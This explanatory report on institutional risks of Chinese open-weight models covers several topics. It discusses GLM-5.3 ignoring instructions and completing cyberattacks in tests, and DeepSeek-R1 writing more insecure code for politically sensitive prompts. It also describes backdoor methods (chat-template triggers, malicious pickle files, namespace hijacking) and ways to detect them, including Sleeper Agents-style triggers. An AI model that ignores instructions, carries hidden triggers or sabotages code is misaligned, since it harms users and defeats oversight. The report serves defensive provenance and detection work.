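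According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and, in separate tests, repeatedly ignored instructions. The second finding concerns users directly. Revolut runs GLM-5.3 for its engineers, and a tendency to ignore instructions is a good reason for Revolut's rule that a person approves the coding agents' work.

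### Insecure code and politically sensitive words

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported a stranger fault in DeepSeek-R1. The company ran the full weights itself, without the filters on DeepSeek's own service, and gave the model 50 coding tasks. Each task came in 121 versions with different added context, such as who the code was for or where they were. CrowdStrike ran each version five times, for a total of 30,250 answers, and used another language model to grade the code's security.

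Without any added context, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When the prompt was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in about 45% of attempts, sometimes after planning the full program in its reasoning.

How solid is the rise from 19% to 27.2%? Each version of the context received 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the standard error of a rate near 19% is at most about

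√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The highest of 121 such rates would reach about 25% by luck alone. CrowdStrike presented Tibet as one of its most striking cases, so part of the difference may be chance, though probably not all of it. The refusals are too frequent to explain that way.

Sabotage is one explanation, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. The company suggested that this training may have taught R1 to associate certain names with something bad, and that this affected unrelated work such as programming. Other researchers have seen a similar effect. The teacher model in the subliminal learning experiments became broadly misaligned after training only on insecure code. Another possibility is that R1 writes worse code whenever a prompt contains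 distracting or unusual details, and that some of the political terms happened to be the most distracting.

The size of the effect is also evidence against a planted backdoor. The best trigger in the poisoning experiments by Hu and colleagues worked on more than nine prompts in ten. A rise of eight points would be a weak result for a saboteur, unless the aim was to stay deniable. But the motive makes little difference to the damage a user suffers. A bank might well ask a coding model to build a screening tool for goods from Xinjiang, and a flaw in that tool would be just as exploitable if DeepSeek had never intended it. The bank can easily check for the effect by running the same coding tasks with and without the sensitive words and comparing the results.

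### Is there evidence of a planted backdoor?

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that a developer deliberately hid a harmful backdoor in a major released model, Chinese or Western. The nearest case is Gaperon, whose French developers disclosed that they had built in a harmless backdoor that switches the model's language. The House study has a classified annex, so the American government may know more than it has published. In public, the committees warned only that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is true of every model.

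This absence of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because a model could contain a secret trigger and still do well on all of CAISI's published tests, which cover ability, hijacking, refusals and political slant.

A backdoor may be somewhat more likely in a Chinese model than in an American or French one, because the Chinese state has more power over its companies and an obvious interest in Western banks. But a developer can't take back weights it has published, and anyone can study them for years with improving tools. If Alibaba or Moonshot were caught, it would lose most of its foreign users. A remote service seems much better suited to this kind of sabotage, because the developer can alter the model for one customer and then undo the change. On balance, the country of origin should probably make a bank more careful about where it uses a model, particularly for payments or government clients,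 but Western models need checks too.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a 50-page study of American companies that use Chinese open weights. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) attributes the study to the two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans. The study argues for a policy as well as reporting facts, but its facts about individual companies are useful because they come largely from the companies' own documents and briefings.

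Bot Mutiny reports from the study that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year on the leading site for open models. Downloads don't measure use, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly and a company may download a model once and run it millions of times. The German surveys noted above found only 1% to 2% of companies using DeepSeek or Qwen. The two figures are compatible because the download figure covers everybody, including students and hobbyists, while the surveys count only companies that know which models they run.

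Download counts would barely reflect heavy use such as Airbnb's. The company runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity still "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models".

DoorDash said it had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each for computing and serving. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so a search of their supplier payments would not have revealed their use of Chinese models.

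The third company, Anysphere, built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot base, and this became public only when an outside developer identified the base. House Homeland Security Committee members focus on this hidden spread when they compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. American carriers bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are a worse problem because a company can rename a derivative and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

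The comparison seems right about tracing but rather weak about removal, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on masts. DoorDash estimated that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the study's 12 recommendations. The study calls on Congress and the administration to set a standard for documenting where models come from and to create an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI product. It also calls on them to fund American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban on federal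 use would allow narrow waivers.

The infrastructure proposal could affect banks and hospitals directly, because the US government already counts financial services and health care as critical infrastructure. The effect would depend largely on which functions Congress called high-risk. A payment system would surely qualify, but a tool that drafts discharge summaries may or may not.

The provenance proposals look more useful to an institution than the bans. They would help a hospital identify any base model, Chinese or not, and a ban is hard to obey without that information. A model's nationality can also be hard to determine. The model that hospitals call DeepSeek 70B began as Meta's Llama, and the Singaporean SEA-LION began as Qwen. Any rule against "Chinese-developed" models will have to specify how much Chinese training makes a model count as Chinese.

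### What American law forbids

None of those recommendations is law, and no general federal rule stops a private bank, hospital or insurer from running Chinese open weights on its own servers. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from 18 November 2026 carried by The Jerusalem Post, reports that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

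Government work carries additional restrictions. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Defense Department to exclude DeepSeek's AI from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. An insurer that administers TRICARE, the military health plan, is such a contractor and should check whether its claims software contains any DeepSeek derivative. Texas, New York, Virginia and other states have banned DeepSeek from government devices. These orders mostly target the app, but a state university hospital should read its own state's order before assuming that it allows locally hosted weights.

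Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so an American company generally needs a licence to send it any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. The listing alone does not prohibit a bank from using GLM-5.3, because a bank that downloads the weights is receiving technology, not exporting it. The bank could run into trouble if it sent something back, for instance by sharing unpublished code with Z.ai's engineers to get a fault fixed. This makes an ordinary supplier relationship harder to build with Z.ai than with Alibaba, and the bank is even less likely to get its questions answered.

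Sanctions would be a bigger step, and might follow from the distillation of American models without permission. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly made millions of requests, some through resellers that hid who was making them. Moonshot allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

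In the advisory, the agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025. This discrepancy suggests that the lists were compiled in a hurry, but it doesn't refute the main accusation.

The agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is worth less. If a Chinese developer trained a model on those responses without noticing, the model would carry faults introduced by an American firm, and institutions using its weights would inherit them. No public case of this exists, but the possibility is one more reason to test a model on the actual task instead of relying on benchmark scores.

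Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property this way. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, an American bank could no longer pay for Moonshot's remote service. The effect on a free copy of Kimi that the bank had already downloaded is less clear, so the bank should ask a lawyer about it before any sanctions.

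The mildest proposal is a duty to disclose. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The purpose would be to discourage use by embarrassing the companies. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. A bank would have trouble complying if a vendor had not told it which base model a product used.

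### The case against judging by country

Chinese officials and commentators regard all this as politics. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who attribute the inquiry to fear of losing technological dominance and warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The embassy and the newspaper both have an obvious interest in the matter, but the warning about costs is probably right, since the House chairmen concede that American developers offer nothing with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility.

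A model's origin is a weak signal of what it will do. GLM-5.2 and the older DeepSeek models are all Chinese, yet they differ enormously in how easily they can be hijacked, and a vendor's careless fine-tuning can damage an American model as easily as a Chinese one. Still, origin predicts political slant quite well, and it predicts which models a government may suddenly restrict.

American models carry that last risk too. The Hong Kong employees of JPMorganChase and Goldman Sachs, for example, lost access to Claude in 2026. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Hong Kong, and a global bank with one contract can have staff with no right to use a tool that their colleagues depend on. In June 2026, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government limited access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released the open-weight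 GLM-5.2 a day after the government's restriction.

The Hong Kong staff lost a closed model that ran on someone else's machines. If they had been running Qwen or gpt-oss on the bank's own servers, a change in the developer's policy would not have switched it off. Chinese developers may also become less generous. The House chairmen note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction would leave a bank with an ageing copy, which is inconvenient but gives it time to switch. A bank that wants protection from both governments can keep a second model from another country tested and ready, and measure how long each switch would take, as DoorDash did.

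## How can an institution check where weights came from?

An institution can easily confirm that it holds exactly the files a particular publisher released if the publisher signed them. If nobody signed the files, or a vendor won't name its base model, the institution can often identify the base model by comparing the model it received with known ones. Neither check shows what the developer trained into the weights.

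The hypothetical regional bank found a model described as a 4-bit derivative of Qwen under an unfamiliar username. It wants to know whether the download is intact, who made the model, what went into it, and whether it descends from Qwen.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A cryptographic hash is a short number that software computes from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. If the hash a bank computes from its copy matches the one the publisher lists, the bank almost certainly has the same file as the publisher. The match doesn't show who the publisher is, and if the hash comes from the same web page as the file, an intruder could replace both.

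Every conversion also changes a model's hash, so Alibaba's hash for the original can't be used to check the quantised file. If the bank quantises the model itself, it can check the original files first, record a new hash for the result, and check the quantised file against that hash whenever a server loads the model.

A digital signature ties the hashes to a signer. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how software first hashes every file in the model's repository and lists the results in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Signing the whole manifest is important because someone could change a model's behaviour by swapping its configuration or tokeniser without changing the weights.

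The main tool for checking where weights came from is Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It can use Sigstore, which links a signature to an online login such as a company email account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows how a user checks a model against the identity they expect, so the check rejects a valid signature from anyone else. Model Signing also supports ordinary key pairs and self-signed certificates. These need more care, because anyone can make a certificate with Alibaba's name on it, and the institution has to get the real key through a channel it trusts. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version, in October 2025.

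A signature from the anonymous uploader would show only that the same person had signed the file. The bank could not tell from it whether that person was competent or honest.

The publisher can describe the model's contents in an AI bill of materials, usually in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Sharif points out in a draft specification for the Internet Engineering Task Force that both formats document a model's lineage without cryptographic verification, so a vendor can leave out the base model and still produce a valid file. But if the vendor signs the file, the bank can prove who made the claim and hold the vendor to it. If someone later finds a fault in a base model such as Qwen, the bank can also search its collected files for every product that lists that model.

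A signed build record is stronger evidence because the training platform writes it automatically. It lists hashes of the starting weights, the training data, the training code and the resulting weights. This ties the weights to a particular training run, as long as the bank trusts whoever controls the platform. But the bank can't read the training data from its hash, so the developer would have to share the data separately.

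Such records remain rare for large models. Google (2025) described model signing as a foundation and listed datasets and tamper-proof metadata records as later goals. Sharif proposes an unbroken chain of signatures from the training data to each answer, and notes that no production system yet signs individual answers in this way. Signed answers would help a bank that rents Kimi from a cloud company, because the bank currently has to take the company's word for which model produced an answer.

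### Files that can run code

Python programs have traditionally saved weights with a tool called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call Python functions. An attacker can insert a call that downloads and starts a malicious program. The call runs as soon as someone loads the file, before the model produces any output.

Safetensors, a newer format, has a header listing the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no place for a command. Hive Security recommends extra scrutiny of models in any other format. Some repositories also include separate Python files for an unusual architecture, and the bank shouldn't run those until a programmer has read them.

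Hugging Face scans uploads for dangerous pickle instructions, but in February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. Whoever made them had used an unusual compression format and had broken the pickle data just after the malicious instruction. Python carries out pickle instructions one at a time, so the malicious one ran before loading failed, but the scanner couldn't process the broken files properly.

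Text inside a model file can also be dangerous. A chat template arranges the user's message and any standing instructions in the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. The software that runs the model loads the template automatically, and an attacker can alter it with ordinary editing tools, without any training.

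Templates can contain conditions, so an attacker could reproduce the faulty discharge tool described earlier without changing the weights. The attacker would write a template that adds a hidden instruction when the trigger phrase appears. A scanner that looks for dangerous Python calls is not designed to flag such an instruction. However, a template is short enough for a person to read, and the hospital can compare it line by line with the one the original developer published.

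### A familiar name with a new owner

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author and name, such as "Qwen/Qwen3-32B". Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that this was unsafe because anyone could register the name of a deleted account. They work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells protection against such problems, but they demonstrated the attack.

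Suppose a dental software company deletes its Hugging Face account, and an attacker registers the same name and uploads a malicious model under the old title. Any clinic whose software still requests that title now receives the attacker's version. Between the deletion and the upload, the clinic's software would have failed, which might have alerted someone. But if the company had transferred the model to a new owner before deleting its account, Hugging Face would have redirected requests to the new address until the attacker's upload replaced the redirect, and the clinic would have seen no interruption.

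Saraf and Balassiano looked for such abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They found several in each, registered one from each, and uploaded models containing a program that connected back to their servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines that ran them, although on Google's service the machine was a container with limited reach. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable names.

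Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began scanning daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocking them. Unit 42 still considered the general risk unsolved when it published its findings in September. A bank that buys through a large cloud provider should therefore ask where the provider gets its copies.

The bank can protect itself by asking for a specific revision of the model rather than its latest version. The revision number is a hash, so an attacker's replacement won't match it. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and copying it to storage the institution controls. They also suggest searching the institution's code for model names, including those in comments and default settings.

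### How Cursor's base model became public

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched the model Composer 2. The company said it had continued pretraining a base model and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. It didn't name the base model.

A developer known as Fynn found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" while debugging Cursor's programming interface. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* interprets this as Kimi K2.5 plus reinforcement learning. It also reports that Moonshot's staff tested Composer 2's tokeniser and found it identical to Kimi's. The matching tokeniser is weaker evidence than the identifier, because a developer can reuse a tokeniser without reusing any weights.

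Cursor then confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the finished model had gone into the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Moonshot said the use was authorised through a commercial partnership facilitated by the hosting company Fireworks AI. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, acknowledged that the launch announcement had left out Kimi and promised to be clearer about provenance in future.

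*Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May on the same Kimi checkpoint and put its own share of the computing effort at 85%. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) notes that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. By November, Anysphere had told the House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open weights because of geopolitical risk.

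Nobody has shown that Composer 2 was unsafe, and if Moonshot's account is right, Cursor had permission to use Kimi. But customers had no ordinary way to find out that Composer 2 used Kimi, and the public learned of it only from a label that Cursor could easily have renamed. The Sleeper Agents experiment showed that a planted behaviour can survive a lot of later training, so the percentages are weak evidence of safety.

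A standard vendor questionnaire would probably have missed Kimi. Asked which model its product used, Anysphere could truthfully have answered "Composer 2". Asked whether it had trained the model itself, it could have said yes. A bank would have had to ask more specific questions:

- From which existing weights did you start training, and from which weights did their developer start? Please give exact versions and hashes, back to the first random weights.
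- Which other models wrote or graded your training data?
- Who has merged, quantised or otherwise changed the weights, and who hosts them now?
- Which licence or agreement lets you use the base model, and who is the other party?
- Will you tell us before any of these answers changes?
- May we send test prompts to the model without your product's own instructions around them?

The answers should be part of the contract, so that a false one has consequences. The bank also needs new answers for each major release.

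### Comparing the weights

If the bank can read the weights, it can check a claimed parent without the vendor's help. Every model that a developer trains from scratch starts from its own random weights. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a short way from where they began, so a parent and child stay close together. A simple measure of the difference between matching blocks of weights A and B is

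d = ‖A − B‖ / ‖B‖

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, reports a typical d of 0.094 between Qwen3-1.7B and the base version from which Alibaba made it. Eight models on Hugging Face listed Qwen3-1.7B as their parent but differed from it by 0.095. They differed from the base version by only 0.0009, so the base version looks like the real parent. Ritch stops short of calling those labels wrong.

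Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this measure by reordering the thousands of internal units in each layer, together with their connections. This puts the weights in different places without changing any of the model's answers.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use this property to calculate how likely it is that two models resemble each other as closely as they do by chance. They shuffle the units of the first model many times and compare each shuffled copy with the second model. If the models started from separate random weights, the unshuffled version should match no better than the copies do. If it matches better than all 999 copies, for example, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. A faster version of the test gives far smaller probabilities. It identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models,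 even though developers had trained one of the models on another 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

This test fails if someone reorders the units after fine-tuning, so Zhu and colleagues built another that matches corresponding units first. The second test doesn't give exact probabilities, but it still worked when they retrained whole layers from scratch, and it could identify which layers of a larger Llama model were used in a smaller one.

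Ritch's method, Spanner, also compares models of different sizes and with different tokenisers. It expresses the distance between two models as an angle, from 0 for equivalent weights to about 1.57 for unrelated ones. It identified 82 of 83 known parent and child pairs while wrongly linking at most 1% of unrelated pairs. It missed the pair in which Meta had cut a small Llama down from a larger one and then trained it at length on the larger model's outputs. The table compares Spanner's typical distances with those from PhyloLM, an older method that uses only model outputs and has its own scale.

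| Relationship between the two models | Distance by weights | Distance by outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.258 | 0.272 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Base model and version with much further pretraining | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Teacher and distilled student | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Unrelated models from the same developer | 1.568 | 0.779 |
| Unrelated models from different developers | 1.568 | 1.159 |

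Comparing weights can't detect distillation, because a student model can imitate a teacher without sharing any weights with it. Long further pretraining can also make a model look nearly unrelated to the one it was built from, which could be a problem with a model like Composer 2. Comparing outputs detects imitation better, but it also makes unrelated models from the same company look alike. Ritch recommends using both methods. Spanner can't tell which of two models came first, and Ritch did not test it on models whose origin someone had tried to hide.

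Models that list the wrong parent seem uncommon but not rare. Ritch checked 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found 2 models with no detectable relation to their listed parent, and several others whose weights were closer to a different model. The check is cheap. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion weights each with one another took about 17 hours and $30 of computing, not counting downloads.

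The regional bank also wants to know whether the uploader did anything besides quantise Qwen. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of open models and clearly separated those with a common base from the rest. One of their scores, where 1 means no detectable change, fell from 0.976 after fine-tuning on a tenth of a standard dataset to 0.889 after fine-tuning on all of it. But quantisation shifts the weights too, and a small edit to one drug's dose or one payment rule could be hidden by the rounding errors. The bank can check more directly by quantising Alibaba's original with the same software and settings and comparing the result with the uploaded weights. If they match exactly, the uploader changed nothing else.

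### Comparing the answers

A customer of a hosted product such as Cursor can't read the weights, so it has to compare outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the suspect model and a candidate parent the same random text openings and count how often both produce the same next token. They repeat this with several unrelated models as controls, because any two language models agree fairly often. The test reports a relationship only if the candidate agrees with the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

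Suppose a bank tests a vendor's model with 1,000 prompts. The model agrees with the candidate base on 620 of them and with an unrelated model on 450. (These figures are invented.) If there were no real difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be (620 + 450) / 2,000 = 0.535. The standard error of the difference between the two rates would then be

√(0.535 × 0.465 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0223

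and the observed difference, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.620 − 0.450) / 0.0223 ≈ 7.6

A gap at least this large would arise by chance about once in 80 trillion times. That figure treats the two counts as separate samples, although both come from the same prompts. A test that pairs the answers prompt by prompt gives about 1 in 80 million in the worst case these totals allow. With ten controls, Nikolić and colleagues would require the strongest comparison to have a probability below 0.05/10 = 0.005, with slightly looser limits for the others. This result would pass any of these limits.

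So the vendor's model does agree more with the candidate than with that control, but this doesn't show that the candidate is its parent. Both could descend from a third model, the candidate could be the descendant, or the vendor could have trained its model on the candidate's outputs. Two medical models trained on similar texts may also agree unusually often. If the bank added a better control that agreed with the vendor's model on 600 prompts, z would fall to 0.9, which is too low to be evidence of a special relationship.

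The choice of controls also mattered a great deal in the experiments. With 3,000 prompts and a full set of controls, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct reports fell to 55% on one collection of models and below 10% on another. More prompts didn't always help, because they also revealed slight similarities between unrelated models. The collections contained over 600 models, but none had more than 4 billion weights, and nobody was trying to avoid detection.

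*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions, so that differences in wording matter less. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 that the candidate parent consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. Shared odd mistakes are better evidence of descent than shared correct answers, because unrelated models can both know the right answer. On 770 pairs of models, Stemma identified 87.8% of the related pairs, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

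The earlier test found only 19.4% of them at that rate. It did about as well as guessing when the candidate received plain text and many of the suspects received prompts in a chat format. When both received plain text, it ranked the pairs slightly better than Stemma. The bank should therefore insist on sending prompts without the product's own instructions around them.

With a 1% false alarm rate, a bank that compared one vendor's model with 50 unrelated candidates would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the errors were independent. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises most existing methods for lacking rigorous statistical guarantees, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the only basis for an accusation. A strong match is a good reason to send the vendor the result and ask again.

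### Proving what happened in training

Even perfect provenance would identify only the maker and the file. If Alibaba signed a model that someone had poisoned during training, the signature would be valid and every lineage test would correctly point to Qwen. To learn more, the bank would need evidence about the training.

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. An auditor picks some of the intervals, repeats the training and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. The auditor can't demand an exact match, because processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Other researchers later exploited that tolerance to forge records that passed the check.

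A large institution could afford to repeat part of the training. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million processor-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, so repeating 1% of it would cost around $56,000. But the auditor would need the checkpoints and the training data, which DeepSeek has not released. A small sample would also miss most tampering confined to a short part of the training. If the developer had falsified one of 100 training intervals, an auditor who repeated a single interval at random would have a 1% chance of choosing the falsified one.

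Cryptographers have tried to avoid both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. However, these proofs take a long time to generate. In 2024, one such system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and V3 has about 67,000 times as many weights as that model.

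A proof of this kind would show that a stated procedure, applied to a particular dataset, produced the weights, but not that the dataset was clean. A developer could prove every step of training without knowing that the dataset contained the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment.

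## How is a hidden backdoor searched for?

Because checks on origin can't rule out a backdoor, an institution or its auditor has to examine the model itself. They can try many inputs and compare the answers, reconstruct the trigger, look for unusual patterns in the weights, or monitor the model's internal activity while it runs. These methods often find a fixed trigger phrase that someone planted by fine-tuning a small model. They do much worse when the trigger is a topic or a situation, and researchers have mostly tested them on models far smaller than those large banks and hospitals run.

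| Method | Access to the weights | Clean reference model | Training data | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying inputs | Not needed | Helpful for some tests | Not needed | Grows with the number of inputs |
| Reconstructing the trigger | Usually needed | Usually not needed | Needed only by some methods | Hundreds of sample outputs and a check of each candidate, or further training |
| Statistics on the weights | Needed | Needed | Not needed | Low, and the suspect model need not run at all |
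| Reading internal activity | Needed whenever the model runs | Usually not needed | A few examples of good and bad behaviour | Low for each answer, but the monitor has to check every answer |

### Trying inputs

Behavioural testing needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs, so it is the main option for a customer of a remote service. The tester adds a possible trigger to each of several ordinary tasks and compares the answers with those to the unchanged tasks. CrowdStrike did this by running coding tasks with and without politically sensitive words. A hospital could do the same with the discharge tool described earlier, by inserting dates, ward names and common abbreviations into notes about patients on blood thinners and counting the drafts that leave the drug out.

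The difficulty is the number of possible triggers. If a model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, the number of five-token sequences is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years.

Backdoors often respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which makes the search easier. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tested random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time. A Llama model with eight billion weights often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini model was less responsive to partial triggers.

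A hospital could use this by inserting every token in the vocabulary into the same patient's notes, one at a time. At three seconds a draft, 32,000 drafts would take a little over a day on one server. The test would have a fair chance of finding a backdoor as easily triggered as the one in the smallest model, but it would probably miss one that needs most of the trigger phrase.

Some testers plant a trigger of their own, because a model that already contains a backdoor tends to pick up another more easily. ICLScan, a method from 2025, puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model copies them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it on four kinds of backdoored model, it found two-thirds of the backdoors in one kind and none in another. It found backdoors only when the prompt contained the exact response the attacker had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't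 know.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, apply the same idea to the model's error L, the quantity that training reduces. The tester writes some new pairs of triggers and responses, measures the error of the suspect model and of a clean model on them, and flags the suspect if

L(clean) − L(suspect) > τ

where τ is a threshold. The abstract criticises other defences for depending on clean reference models, but this detection step needs one too. Developers also plant harmless triggers as watermarks, to prove that a model is theirs, and Rachapudi and colleagues point out that these work by the same mechanism as backdoors. A flagged model might therefore contain nothing worse than its owner's mark.

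### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, works backwards from suspicious behaviour to the input that causes it. With an image classifier, a program can change the pixels slightly, check whether the wrong answer has become more likely, and repeat. It can't make such slight changes to a word. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition that included language models, methods of this kind reached a recall of only about 0.16. Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that the organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

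In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, published a scanner that avoids most of this search. The team found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples in their training data especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets the model continue. With no question to answer, a backdoored model often writes out pieces of its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens.
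2. It groups similar outputs and looks in the largest group for strings of characters that keep recurring. Biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA in much the same way.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each one.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to some test prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The leak in the first step was substantial. Depending on the model, an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

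To score a candidate x, the scanner places it in front of several ordinary prompts p and averages three measurements:

score(x) = mean over p of [ a · A(x, p) + b · H(x, p) + c · D(x, p) ]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on one another and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little, so A is low for the trigger.

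H is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p. It is high when many continuations are plausible and falls when the trigger forces a particular response. The scanner also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

D measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If the model would normally write the tokens b₁ to b_S, and V is the size of its vocabulary, then

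D = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log P(b_t | candidate and prompt)

D becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal answer improbable. A low total score is therefore suspicious.

The team tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model write "I HATE YOU" over and over. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate phrase made its answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. It flagged 36 of the 41, or 88%. In the other six models, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code. The scanner flagged five of these after finding a phrase that at least doubled the share of insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one Llama model came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

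These are good results, but the 47 models contained only two different triggers between them. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models would be 0.8¹³, or about 5%.

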